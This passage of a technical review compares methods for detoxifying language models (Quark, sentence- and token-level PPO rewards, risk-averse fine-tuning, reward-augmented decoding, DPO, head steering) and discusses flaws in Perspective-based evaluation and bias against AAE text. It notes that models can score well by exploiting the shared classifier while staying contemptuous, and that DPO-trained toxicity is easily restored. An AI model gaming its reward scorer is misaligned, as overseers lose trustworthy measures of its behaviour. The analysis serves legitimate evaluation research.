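Training on the best quantile alone gives by far the lowest toxicity but makes the text much worse. The share of distinct pairs falls from 0.79 to 0.43, and this loss of variety probably explains part of the lower maximum toxicity. Removing the quantile tokens as well makes the result worse than the full method on all three measures. So learning from bad texts, with a token that marks them as bad, gives a better trade-off than plain filtering. The other settings mostly involve trade-offs. A larger β lowers perplexity but slightly raises toxicity, while more quantiles do the reverse.

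### What raters preferred, and the shared scorer

Quark was both trained and tested with Perspective, so some of the fall in toxicity could come from changes that lower Perspective's scores but make no difference to human readers. The WritingPrompts test does not rule this out, because it uses different prompts but still scores the outputs with Perspective.

Lu and colleagues had human raters compare Quark's continuations of 100 prompts with those of each rival, using three raters per pair. On RealToxicityPrompts, the raters found Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of pairs, more toxic in 7%, and no different in 72%. The automatically measured toxicity probability fell more sharply, from 52% to 3.5%, but it describes the worst of 25 continuations, whereas the raters saw ordinary ones.

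Raters were evenly split between Quark and PPO on toxicity, with 12% favoring each. They were also evenly split between Quark and DAPT, a model that was only trained further, in the ordinary way, on non-toxic text. The paper's text claims that raters found Quark less toxic than every rival, but the ratings it reports contradict this for PPO and DAPT. Perspective gives DAPT a toxicity probability of 0.360, ten times Quark's. That gap may come from rare outputs that a small sample misses or from differences that only Perspective detects, and the ratings aren't enough to tell which. On WritingPrompts, raters did prefer Quark to PPO on toxicity, by 15% to 8%.

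Raters preferred Quark to GPT-2 on fluency by 26% to 19%, although GPT-2 has the lower perplexity. Each rival was compared with Quark on about 200 pairs, so the gap is roughly 52 votes to 38. That could be chance, but it shows no sign of damage to fluency. The printed samples also stay on topic. For example, Quark continues an opening about Obama and hate crimes legislation by saying that he would work to have the law applied fairly, which is bland but follows from the prompt.

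Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, scored Quark's published model with a different classifier, toxic-bert, which is one of the Detoxify models. On the more toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, Quark averaged 2.59, on a scale where higher means less toxic. The smallest GPT-2 averaged 1.66, and a small GPT-2 that they had trained with PPO on toxic-bert itself averaged 2.56, about the same as Quark. The models differ in size, and toxic-bert and Perspective both derive from Jigsaw's labels, but the result makes it unlikely that Quark had only learned Perspective's quirks.

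### Rewarding each sentence for the change it makes

Wu and colleagues kept PPO and changed the timing of the reward. Perspective scores the text after each sentence, and the sentence earns the fall in toxicity that it causes:

rⱼ = T(y₁ … yⱼ₋₁) − T(y₁ … yⱼ)

Here T is the toxicity score and yⱼ is the j-th sentence. A sentence that makes the text more toxic has a negative reward.

Take the text "The mayor spoke for an hour. The fool can barely read a timetable. Then everyone went home." Suppose the empty text scores 0 and the scores after each sentence are 0.05, 0.60 and 0.55. The sentence rewards are then −0.05, −0.55 and +0.05, which add up to −0.55. The whole-text reward is one minus the final score, or 0.45, which is exactly 1 more than the sum of the sentence rewards.

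They differ by 1 for any other text as well. When the sentence rewards are added up, every intermediate score appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel:

Σⱼ rⱼ = T(empty) − T(whole text) = (1 − T(whole text)) − (1 − T(empty))

The last bracket is the same for every text. Because the sum telescopes, the policy gains nothing by writing an insult and retracting it later. It receives a penalty when the insult raises the toxicity score, and the retraction earns a reward only for the amount by which it lowers the score.

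Adding a constant c to every reward also leaves the optimum of the penalised objective unchanged. It multiplies both each text's weight and the normalising sum Z by exp(c/β), so the probabilities stay the same. The sentence rewards and the whole-text reward therefore have the same best policy for a given β, provided that training gives early and late rewards equal weight, which not every PPO setup does. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (Cao, Shu and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1999 proof by Andrew Ng and colleagues that rewards of this form can shorten training without changing the optimal policy.

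### Why the same total teaches faster

The gain comes from how PPO assigns credit. In the usual setup, a second network called the value model reads the text so far and predicts how much reward is still to come. At each token, PPO calculates a surprise, which is the reward received plus the change in the prediction:

δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

A token's advantage is its own surprise plus all the later ones, shrunk by a factor λ for every token in between:

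Aₜ = δₜ + λ·δₜ₊₁ + λ²·δₜ₊₂ + …

Early in training, the value model predicts little more than the average reward. If a typical text has a final toxicity of 0.20, the model predicts a whole-text reward of 0.80 at every point, whatever the text contains. For the text about the mayor, the only error appears at the last token, where the reward is 0.45 instead of 0.80, a difference of −0.35.

If each sentence has 16 tokens and λ is 0.95, the end of the second sentence receives 0.95¹⁶, or 44%, of this surprise. With sentence rewards, the value model predicts −0.20 at every point, and a surprise comes at the end of each sentence. The advantages for the last token of each sentence are as follows.

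| | Score so far | Sentence reward | Advantage, whole-text reward | Advantage, sentence rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mayor spoke for an hour. | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.07 | −0.24 |
| The fool can barely read a timetable. | 0.60 | −0.55 | −0.15 | −0.44 |
| Then everyone went home. | 0.55 | +0.05 | −0.35 | +0.25 |

With the whole-text reward, "Then everyone went home" gets most of the blame only because it comes last. With sentence rewards, the insult gets the most blame, and the harmless ending becomes more likely. The first sentence still gets some blame for what followed it.

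The misplaced blame averages out over many samples, as it does for the word "him" in the referee example. The value model also improves, and once it has learned to lower its prediction as soon as "fool" appears, the surprise occurs at that word with either reward. With a perfect value model, each token would have the same advantage under both rewards, because the model's predictions for the two would differ by exactly the amounts that the sentence rewards add. Sentence rewards therefore supply information that the value model would otherwise need many samples to learn.

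### Results for sentence-level rewards

Wu and colleagues report the highest toxicity among four continuations per prompt, so their numbers are lower than those for 25 continuations. They average the results over three training runs.

| | Maximum toxicity of 4 | Perplexity | Distinct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.192 | 9.58 | 0.947 |
| PPO, whole-text reward | 0.130 | 11.75 | 0.943 |
| PPO, sentence rewards | 0.081 | 9.77 | 0.949 |

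The whole-text reward cut toxicity by a third and raised perplexity by 23%, while sentence rewards cut toxicity by more than half and raised perplexity by 2%. During training, toxicity fell much faster with sentence rewards, and perplexity stayed low throughout.

The two rewards share an optimum, so in principle the apparently better trade-off with sentence rewards reflects faster learning. The higher perplexity under the whole-text reward is consistent with this. When harmless sentences are penalised, the updates change the policy in ways unrelated to toxicity, and it drifts from GPT-2 without becoming less toxic. The experiment may also favour sentence rewards. To save memory, Wu and colleagues used the smallest GPT-2 as the value model for a much larger policy, and sentence rewards help more when the value model is weak. The gain is still useful to someone with a fixed training budget,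 but it should shrink with a larger value model or a longer run.

Sentence-level rewards require one query to Perspective per sentence instead of one per text. The texts were 48 tokens long, enough for only a few sentences. Longer texts would need more queries and would probably benefit more. Here too, Perspective provides both the reward and the test score, and all the evidence on detoxification comes from automatic evaluation.

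### Rewards for single tokens

Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation*, take the idea down to the token. They derive the reward from Bayes' rule. If c stands for "this text is non-toxic", the ideal policy is

π(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, c) ∝ π₀(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) · P(c | y₁ … yₜ) / P(c | y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The fraction is the classifier's probability that the text is non-toxic after the token, divided by that probability before it. If "The mayor is a" has a 90% chance of being non-toxic and "fool" reduces this to 30%, the ideal policy produces "fool" a third as often as before, relative to a token that doesn't change the score. Li and colleagues pass the difference between the two probabilities through a sigmoid function and use the result as the reward.

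Unlike Wu and colleagues, they update each token on its own reward and ignore what follows. A word that leads up to an insult but isn't rude itself is not penalized, so the policy might learn to begin an insult and change direction just before the rude word. They also sort the rewards into quantiles and add random noise within each one, so the policy learns roughly which tokens are better but cannot follow the classifier's exact preferences. When they left out this step in their experiments on positive and negative sentiment, both accuracy and diversity declined as training went on.

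Their reward comes from a classifier they trained on Jigsaw data, but they test with Perspective. They also reran PPO and Quark themselves, on the same non-toxic prompts that Lu and colleagues used.

| | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 0.520 | 11.31 | 0.85 |
| PPO | 0.288 | 0.130 | 18.22 | 0.82 |
| Quark | 0.237 | 0.118 | 17.23 | 0.81 |
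| Token-level rewards | 0.206 | 0.105 | 15.45 | 0.80 |

Token-level rewards do better on toxicity and perplexity and slightly worse on diversity. But Quark's toxicity probability here is more than three times the 0.035 that Lu and colleagues reported, and its perplexity is 17.23 instead of 12.47. If these runs of Quark and PPO also used the new classifier as their reward, the gap gives a rough idea of how much it helps to use the same scorer for training and evaluation, though other differences in the setup could explain some of it.

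Li and colleagues also trained a version of their method with one reward per text, and it learned much more slowly. Part of their method's benefit is therefore faster learning, as with sentence rewards.

Cao and colleagues instead ask a second language model, GPT-3.5, to mark the toxic passages in each continuation. The marked tokens receive a separate reward, which PPO combines with one minus the Perspective score for the whole text. GPT-2 Large learned faster with this combination than with Perspective alone. It also learned faster with GPT-3.5's marks alone than with Perspective alone, even though progress was measured with Perspective. These rewards do not telescope, so they can change which policy is best as well as how quickly training finds it. That could make the result better or worse, depending on whether GPT-3.5 identifies toxicity more accurately than Perspective in a given case.

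### Training on the worst outputs

All the rewards so far are used to improve an average, which can hide rare abuse. Suppose one policy writes nine continuations with a toxicity of 0.02 and a tenth with 0.90, while another writes ten with 0.12. The first scores better in ordinary training because its average is lower, at 0.108. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, averages only the worst share α of the outcomes. With α at 0.1, the second policy scores better because its CVaR is 0.12, compared with 0.90 for the first.

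Chaudhary and colleagues build this into PPO, starting from a GPT-2 that has already had supervised fine-tuning on non-toxic text. PPO trains on whole batches at first, then drops more and more of the best-scoring continuations until only the worst share α of each batch remains. The start is slow because a policy also has to learn from its successes. Since a batch mixes many prompts, the worst texts will often come from the hardest prompts.

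When toxic-bert was used for both the reward and the test, this raised the average score on the more toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts to 2.83, from 2.56 with ordinary PPO. On openings from Jigsaw's comments, the score rose from 1.69 to 2.06. The differences are several times the spread between training runs, and the share of distinct pairs was no lower.

They measured perplexity only in a related task, where GPT-2 had to finish film reviews on a positive note. It was 43.96 for the original GPT-2, 44.32 after ordinary PPO and 47.39 after risk-averse training. Unusually, they computed perplexity on a fixed set of human-written reviews, so a high value means that the trained model has become worse at predicting normal text. When they made training more risk-averse by lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2, the reward rose from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.34 to 48.61. Stronger risk aversion therefore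 reduced fluency, at least in that task.

Choosing α before training is awkward if different users want different amounts of caution. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one policy that takes α as an input, so users can set it when generating text. Their main experiments use Pythia-70M, a very small open model, and again use toxic-bert for both the reward and the test. For comparison, they also train separate policies for fixed levels of α with Chaudhary and colleagues' method. The table gives the average toxicity of the worst continuations.

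| Share of worst continuations | Pythia | Trained for the worst 10% | Trained for the worst 90% | Adjustable policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.460 | 0.105 | 0.292 | 0.105 |
| 40% | 0.440 | 0.098 | 0.191 | 0.096 |
| 60% | 0.420 | 0.092 | 0.121 | 0.090 |
| 80% | 0.400 | 0.086 | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The adjustable policy works, but the table gives little reason to adjust it. The policy trained for the worst 10% is nearly as good at every level, and at 80% it is no worse than the one trained for the worst 90%. If toxicity were the only concern, everyone could use the most cautious setting. Adjusting it would be useful if more caution made the output less helpful or less varied, as Liu and colleagues argue, but this comparison measures neither helpfulness nor variety.

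They also used the language model Gemma 4 as a second judge, because toxic-bert had supplied the reward. Gemma rated the adjustable policy safer than the untrained Pythia in more than 97% of comparisons on these prompts, but it did not rate fluency.

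## The same scores used without reinforcement learning

PPO and Quark change a model's parameters by sampling text from it, scoring the text and training on the result. Developers can also use toxicity scores, or the human labels behind them, to steer a model as it generates text, without changing its parameters. Or they can use them to build pairs of toxic and non-toxic examples for simpler training. If these methods reduce toxicity as much without doing more damage to the text, there is little reason to use reinforcement learning for detoxification.

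### Reward-augmented decoding

Deng and Raffel leave GPT-2 Large unchanged and adjust its next-token probabilities. At each step, they take the k most probable tokens, with k set to 20 or 50. A reward model built from the smallest GPT-2 predicts a reward ρ for the text with each candidate added, between 0 and 1, where 1 means non-toxic. They multiply each candidate's probability by exp(β·ρ), rescale the results to sum to one, and sample the next token.

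A larger β means stronger steering here, whereas in a KL penalty it holds the policy closer to the original model. Users can change β without any retraining. The table uses invented probabilities and rewards to show how β affects three possible next words after "The new mayor is a".

| | Reward | GPT-2 | β = 10 | β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fool | 0.20 | 30% | 0.03% | under 0.001% |
| lawyer | 0.95 | 50% | 87.1% | 99.998% |
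| Muslim | 0.85 | 20% | 12.8% | 0.002% |

With β at 10, the insult almost disappears and both harmless words remain possible. With β at 100, a gap of 0.1 between the harmless words' scores eliminates one of them. Because the classifiers are biased against mentions of minorities, strong steering could remove those mentions altogether. Deng and Raffel give no separate results for text about particular groups.

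The multiplication resembles the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, which reweights each complete text by the exponential of its reward. Reaching that optimum one token at a time would require the average of exp(r/β) over everything GPT-2 could generate after each candidate token. Deng and Raffel replace this average with a single prediction, so their reward model must predict from an unfinished text how toxic the finished one will be. They train it on every prefix of each human-written comment, with the whole comment's label as the target. Longer prefixes get more weight. In a three-token comment, the weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

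These are their results with k at 20, on the usual 10,000 non-toxic prompts.

| | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.384 | 0.257 | 11.31 | 0.85 |
| β = 10 | 0.265 | 0.076 | 12.54 | 0.81 |
| β = 50 | 0.183 | 0.014 | 13.06 | 0.81 |
| β = 100 | 0.148 | 0.005 | 13.70 | 0.81 |
| β = 300 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 19.97 | 0.76 |

Up to a β of 100, toxicity falls steeply and perplexity rises by about a fifth. At 300, toxicity falls only a little further and the text is clearly worse. Perplexity is low partly because the model is limited to its 20 most likely tokens (k = 20), which makes its text predictable with or without a reward. With k = 50 and β = 50, expected maximum toxicity is still 0.183, but perplexity rises to 17.62.

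The same reward model also works, but less well, on LLaMA 65B, which is about 85 times as large as GPT-2 Large. With β at 100, expected maximum toxicity falls only from 0.337 to 0.232. A β of 500 lowers it to 0.133 but raises perplexity from 10.42 to 28.64. Deng and Raffel suspect that the reward model scores some texts wrongly because LLaMA splits words into tokens differently.

### Direct preference optimisation

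Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does change the model's parameters, but it trains on a fixed set of pairs. Each pair has a prompt, a preferred continuation y₊ and a rejected one y₋. The method starts from the formula for the optimal policy, π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, and solves it for the reward:

r(y) = β · log( π*(y) / π₀(y) ) + β · log Z

Z is the same for every continuation of a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. If the chance of preferring y₊ depends on the difference in reward through a sigmoid function σ, training can make the observed preferences likely by minimising

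loss = −log σ( β · log P − β · log N )

where P is π(y₊)/π₀(y₊) and N is π(y₋)/π₀(y₋). There is no separate reward model, and the policy writes nothing during training.

The loss depends only on the gap between P and N. It is the same whether the clean text becomes ten times as likely and the toxic text's probability doesn't change, or the clean text becomes half as likely and the toxic text's probability falls to a twentieth of what it was. In the second case, the lost probability goes to texts outside the pair, and the data contain no information about whether those texts are any good.

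Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, applied DPO to GPT-2 Medium. They prompted GPT-2 with sentences from Wikipedia to get a clean continuation of each. To get a toxic continuation, they steered GPT-2 towards text that a simple toxicity classifier, trained on Jigsaw's comments, would flag. They made 24,576 pairs this way, but about 6,000 were enough for training.

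The model's average toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts chosen because they provoke extremely toxic text. Its perplexity on human-written Wikipedia text rose from 21.7 to 23.34, so it became slightly worse at predicting ordinary prose. The overlap between its continuations of Wikipedia sentences and the real ones hardly changed.

### What DPO changed inside GPT-2

Lee and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network responsible for the change. Each of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers contains a block that adds a weighted sum of 4,096 stored vectors to the model's internal state x:

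output = Σᵢ mᵢ · vᵢ, with mᵢ = f( x · kᵢ )

Each vector vᵢ makes some words more likely and others less likely. Its key kᵢ determines when it is active, and the function f turns negative inputs into values near zero. The researchers compared the stored vectors with their classifier and found some that promote swear words and others that promote words such as "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". Subtracting one of these vectors from the state in the last layer reduced average toxicity from 0.453 to 0.305, which is good evidence that they help to produce toxic text.

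DPO left the vectors, and nearly everything else in the network, practically unchanged. Every set of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. But many tiny changes across the layers together shifted x so that it matched the toxic keys less well. If x · kᵢ drops from 3 to −1, for example, the corresponding vector contributes almost nothing.

The model had therefore learned to avoid its toxic vectors without losing them, and Lee and colleagues could restore the toxic behaviour with a simple intervention. This may also help explain why perplexity rose so little. The experiments covered only one small model trained with one algorithm, so they don't establish that PPO works in the same way.

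### Steering selected attention heads

A third approach edits the model's internal state directly. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) works with attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. The method records the heads' outputs for pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences with the same meaning, then averages the differences to get a direction for each head. During generation, it pushes the heads' outputs in the non-toxic direction.

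Earlier versions of this technique chose heads whose output best predicts toxicity. A head can predict toxicity merely because it responds to a topic that attracts abuse, and pushing it would disturb the topic. Wang and colleagues instead rank heads by an estimate of the *probability of necessity and sufficiency*. This is the probability that the text would be toxic with a certain feature and non-toxic without it:

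PNS = P( Y(Z = z) = y and Y(Z ≠ z) ≠ y )

Here Z is the feature, Y is the toxicity label, and Y(Z = z) is the label the text would have if Z were set to z. Nobody can observe the same text with and without the feature, so Wang and colleagues estimate a lower bound with a linear model. The model adjusts for what the heads have in common, such as topic and style, which a second network summarises. The result depends on those assumptions, and they do not claim to have identified the true causal structure.

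They also compute a separate direction for each input from the most similar sentences in their data, since a threat and a sneer may need different corrections. They report that their method reduces toxicity by at most 5.34% more than competing methods, which is a modest gain. They also report that fluency is preserved and that selecting heads is seven times faster.

Another variant fine-tunes the chosen heads to raise their PNS score. Wang and colleagues suggest that this makes the model safer even without steering, but the objective trains heads to encode toxicity more distinctly and does not directly discourage toxic output. The fine-tuning more plausibly helps by making later steering more precise.

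### Two baselines in one table

*Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* compares most of these approaches, listing twelve results for GPT-2 Large. PPO and Quark have perplexities of 14.27 and 12.47, compared with 25.57 for untreated GPT-2. They therefore appear to roughly halve perplexity, which would be a sign of repetitive text.

Most of the rows come from *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. In it, Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck say they copied the PPO and Quark results from Lu and colleagues and ran DPO themselves. Lu and colleagues' own table gives very different figures for GPT-2. The main results are sorted by origin below.

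| | Source of the figures | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Distinct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Lu and colleagues | 0.527 | 11.31 | 0.85 |
| PPO | Lu and colleagues | 0.218 | 14.27 | 0.80 |
| Quark | Lu and colleagues | 0.196 | 12.47 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 | Weng and colleagues | 0.385 | 25.57 | 0.87 |
| DPO | Weng and colleagues | 0.180 | 21.59 | 0.76 |
| TRACE | Weng and colleagues | 0.187 | 27.51 | 0.87 |

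PPO and Quark raise perplexity relative to the baseline they were published with. The fall from 25.57 to 14.27 appears only because two sets of measurements were combined, so it does not show that PPO's text had collapsed. Combining them also makes DAPT, at 0.428, look more toxic than untreated GPT-2, although DAPT lowered toxicity in the comparison its figures came from.

The difference between the two GPT-2 perplexities, 11.31 and 25.57, is harder to explain, because both papers describe the same model, prompts, sampling method and scoring model. The papers may have averaged over texts differently. Lu and colleagues' table may even mix the two kinds of average, since it lists DAPT at 31.21. Compared with 11.31, that would mean further training on clean text nearly tripled perplexity, while compared with 25.57 the rise would be a believable 22%. If the table does mix them, Quark's large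 fluency advantage over DAPT and the methods that steer GPT-2 during generation is partly an artefact too.

Human ratings avoid both problems. When Lu and colleagues compared Quark with DExperts, one of those steering methods, raters found Quark less toxic in 14% of pairs and more toxic in 10%. They found it more fluent in 26% and less fluent in 21%. That lead in fluency is small compared with the gap between the two methods' perplexities, 12.47 and 32.41.

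Weng and colleagues measured both DPO and TRACE, so the two can be compared fairly. Like reward-augmented decoding, TRACE reweights GPT-2's next-token probabilities, but it estimates the toxicity of possible continuations with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model of text that makes it possible to sum exactly over all of them. They trained the hidden Markov model on ten million texts from GPT-2. The toxicity probability is 0.026 for both methods, but TRACE keeps GPT-2's variety and DPO loses a good deal of it. On another model, Gemma-2B, DPO again reduced the share of distinct pairs, from 0.86 to 0.74. GPT-4o mini nevertheless rated DPO's text as more fluent than the original Gemma-2B's, at 3.94 out of 5 against 3.76.

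TRACE's toxicity classifier is crude. It gives each token in the vocabulary a fixed weight and multiplies the weights together, so it can't use context. This is still enough to cut the toxicity probability from 0.254 to 0.026, which suggests that the standard test largely measures vocabulary. A method could do well on the test by avoiding rude words and still produce text that is polite but contemptuous.

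### Perspective's changes and its closure

The two toxicity baselines differ at least partly because Perspective changed. Deng and Raffel rescored the published outputs of several methods in May and June 2023, which shows how large the change was.

| Expected maximum toxicity | Earlier published score | Rescored in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 0.384 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.270 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.242 |
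| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.201 |

The same texts scored 27% to 37% lower when rescored. DExperts' toxicity probability fell from 0.128 to 0.021, a bigger improvement than many new methods achieve. A new method with an expected maximum toxicity of 0.25 would beat DExperts' published score but lose to its rescored one.

Deng and Raffel did not rescore PPO and Quark with the newer version of Perspective. Both had trained on Perspective's scores, so the newer version would have produced different models, and Deng and Raffel kept the figures from Lu and colleagues. This favours reward-augmented decoding, because the other methods' scores fell when they were rescored. If Quark's score fell by the same proportion, it would be between 0.12 and 0.14, slightly better than reward-augmented decoding with β at 100. This is a rough guess, since an update may change low scores by a different proportion.

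Hartmann and colleagues, citing Pozzobon and colleagues (2023), report that rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models in the toxicity part of HELM, a widely used set of language-model tests. The updates were reasonable because slurs and coded insults change, but users could not request an older version.

They also note that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit. This is harmless for continuations of 20 tokens, but it might matter for a test in *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations*, where steering reduced expected maximum toxicity from 0.369 to 0.156 in continuations of 1,000 tokens. Unless the researchers split these texts first, Perspective would have scored only the opening of each.

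Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access to Perspective in February 2026, ahead of the shutdown at the end of the year, and offers no help with moving to another service. It gives lower demand for a standalone tool as one reason. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The archive is a fixed reference for those texts, but it can't be used to score what a new model writes.

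None of the replacements Hartmann and colleagues consider is fully satisfactory. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind it, as Jigsaw did with Perspective. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma can be downloaded, but they take a written policy as part of their input, so two papers can use the same model with different definitions of toxicity. Detoxify covers only seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or a calibrated open classifier alongside them. Publishing the generated texts would also help comparisons between methods, since anyone could then score all of them with the same classifier.

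### Paying once or at every token

After PPO, Quark or DPO training, a model writes at its normal speed. Reward-augmented decoding has to run its reward model on 20 candidates for every token. Deng and Raffel estimate that this takes 3.4 billion operations, compared with 1.42 billion for GPT-2 Large itself, so the total cost is 3.4 times the normal one. For LLaMA 65B, which needs about 129 billion operations per token, the same surcharge adds only 3%. (Storing the intermediate results for all candidates also takes memory, which these estimates leave out.)

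A rough calculation shows how much text a model must generate before training it takes less compute than adjusting its output during decoding. Suppose reinforcement learning takes five passes through the model per training token: one to write it, one for the reference model's probability, and three for the update. Training on 150,000 continuations of 20 tokens, about what Faal and colleagues used, involves three million tokens. For GPT-2 Large, this takes as much compute as the extra decoding work for about 6 million tokens, or some 310,000 short continuations. The standard test alone requires 250,000. For LLaMA 65B, the equivalent is about 570 million tokens. Real PPO runs take more compute because they also train a value model and often reuse each sample several times.

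TRACE uses a hidden Markov model, which took about 20 hours to prepare for GPT-2 Large on one graphics card. After that, fitting a new toxicity classifier takes about ten seconds, and generation is only about 10% slower.

For a model that anyone can download, the choice of method may also depend on how easily users can undo it. A user can leave out the reward model, but the effects of training are part of the parameters and so are harder to remove, although Lee and colleagues' experiment suggests not much harder.

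## What human raters find when a model has been tuned to a toxicity score

Most of the evidence that detoxification works comes from toxicity classifiers rather than people. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) asked human raters to judge text from models with very low Perspective toxicity scores. The raters judged most of the texts that Perspective still rated as highly toxic to be harmless. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found that detoxification made models much worse at handling African American English and text that mentions minorities.

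Both studies lowered a toxicity score without reinforcement learning, but much of what they found should apply to any method that lowers such a score.

### Three ways to lower the score

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web text, and tried three interventions to reduce toxicity.

The researchers first scored every training document with Perspective, removed those above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents. Only 0.6% of C4 scores 0.5 or more, so this filter removed a lot of harmless text.

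They also filtered outputs. The model writes up to four continuations, and a BERT classifier trained on Civil Comments scores each one. The program returns the first that scores below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring of the four if none does. Finally, they steered the model during generation with PPLM (plug-and-play language models), which trains a small toxicity classifier on the model's internal state. At each token, PPLM shifts that state towards lower predicted toxicity while keeping the next-token probabilities close to the originals.

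| | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Correlation of Perspective with raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Data filtered at 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Filtered outputs | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Filtered data and outputs | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| All three | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

With both filters, the share of non-toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries fell from 44% to 1%, leaving almost no room for improvement on this test.

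### How the raters judged

For each version of the model, Welbl and colleagues prepared 300 continuations of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. At least three people from a pool of 49 rated each continuation. They saw the prompt too but judged only whether the continuation added toxicity, using the labels from Perspective's instructions. A text's human score is the share of its ratings that were "toxic" or "very toxic", excluding "not sure" ratings.

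The continuations were longer than usual, at up to 100 tokens, because 20 tokens often give a rater too little context. They also ended with a complete sentence, because a cut in the middle of a word can leave "ass" at the end of a harmless text. Detoxified models rarely produce text with high toxicity scores, so the researchers deliberately selected more of it for rating and then weighted the ratings to compensate.

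Agreement among raters was fair, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed over things such as sarcasm, quoted insults and rudeness towards Nazis. About 62% of raters reported that this unpleasant work affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic text, which is one reason to use classifiers where they are good enough.

### Where people and Perspective disagreed

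Models with lower average Perspective scores also tended to get lower average toxicity scores from human raters, so the interventions did reduce toxicity.

Human raters and Perspective disagreed about the texts that Perspective still scored high. Welbl and colleagues compared the two on continuations with a Perspective score above 0.75. As the interventions became stronger, the average Perspective score for these texts stayed at about 0.85, while the average human score fell almost to zero. The high-scoring texts included tasting notes for a beer (0.90) and an advertisement for a course in double bass and bassoon (0.95). Only three texts scored above 0.75 with all three interventions combined, so the result for that combination is based on very little data.

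Much of this would happen even if the classifier's error rates stayed the same. A classifier might flag 90% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If a model writes 10,000 texts and 500 are toxic, the classifier flags 450 toxic texts and 95 harmless ones, so most flagged texts are toxic. If detoxification reduces the number of toxic texts to 10, the classifier flags 9 of them and about 100 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten flagged texts are harmless.

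Output filtering probably adds to the loss of agreement with human ratings. It removes most of the texts that both BERT and Perspective score as toxic, and leaves those on which the two classifiers disagree. This may be why the correlation with human ratings is lowest with both filters. PPLM did not lower the correlation, so not every detoxification method reduces agreement.

Very small differences in toxicity probability are hard to interpret. In reward-augmented decoding, for example, the strongest setting lowered toxicity only a little further but made perplexity much worse. Human readers might well have noticed only the change in perplexity.

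Some of the false alarms involve the word "gay", which appeared in 0.7% of everything the original model wrote but in 4.1% of its texts that scored above 0.5 for toxicity. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, the share of high-scoring texts with the word was 30.2%, but that model produced far fewer such texts, so it didn't necessarily write the word more often. One of the researchers checked 50 of the continuations and judged 34% toxic, 32% harmless and the rest unclear.

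### What the model lost

Welbl and colleagues measured the language models' loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, on human-written text. They included a smaller model trained on unfiltered data for comparison.

| | Original, 1.4 billion parameters | Data filtered at 0.05 | Unfiltered, 417 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, documents scoring below 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.47 | 2.55 |
| Loss, documents scoring 0.5 or more | 2.62 | 3.52 | 2.91 |
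| Loss, Wikipedia articles | 2.87 | 3.14 | 3.19 |
| Accuracy on LAMBADA | 50.1% | 34.9% | 41.9% |

The filtered model's perplexity more than doubled on toxic documents, as intended, but it also rose by about 19% on the cleanest documents. The model also did worse than one less than a third of its size on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can use distant context. Some of this damage may come from removing 78% of the training documents, regardless of what they contained.

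Raters found the filtered model about as fluent as the original. They judged 97% of its continuations comprehensible, compared with 98% of the original's, and 98% of each model's continuations grammatical, so a check of fluency alone would have missed the damage.

The damage was also uneven across groups. The original model predicted sentences about actresses and actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but after filtering, loss rose more for actresses. Among the ethnic groups tested, loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted better than text about European Americans. Loss also rose more on tweets in AAE than on tweets in white-aligned English, although the original model was already worse at AAE.

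Perspective gives tweets in AAE an average score of 0.36, compared with 0.26 for those in white-aligned English. Given tweets as prompts, the filtered model had a toxicity probability of 0.22 for AAE and 0.14 for white-aligned English. Human raters saw no such gap, with average scores of 0.02 and 0.04, though with only 100 texts per group, the margins of error are as large as the scores.

### How little a filter can show up in the loss

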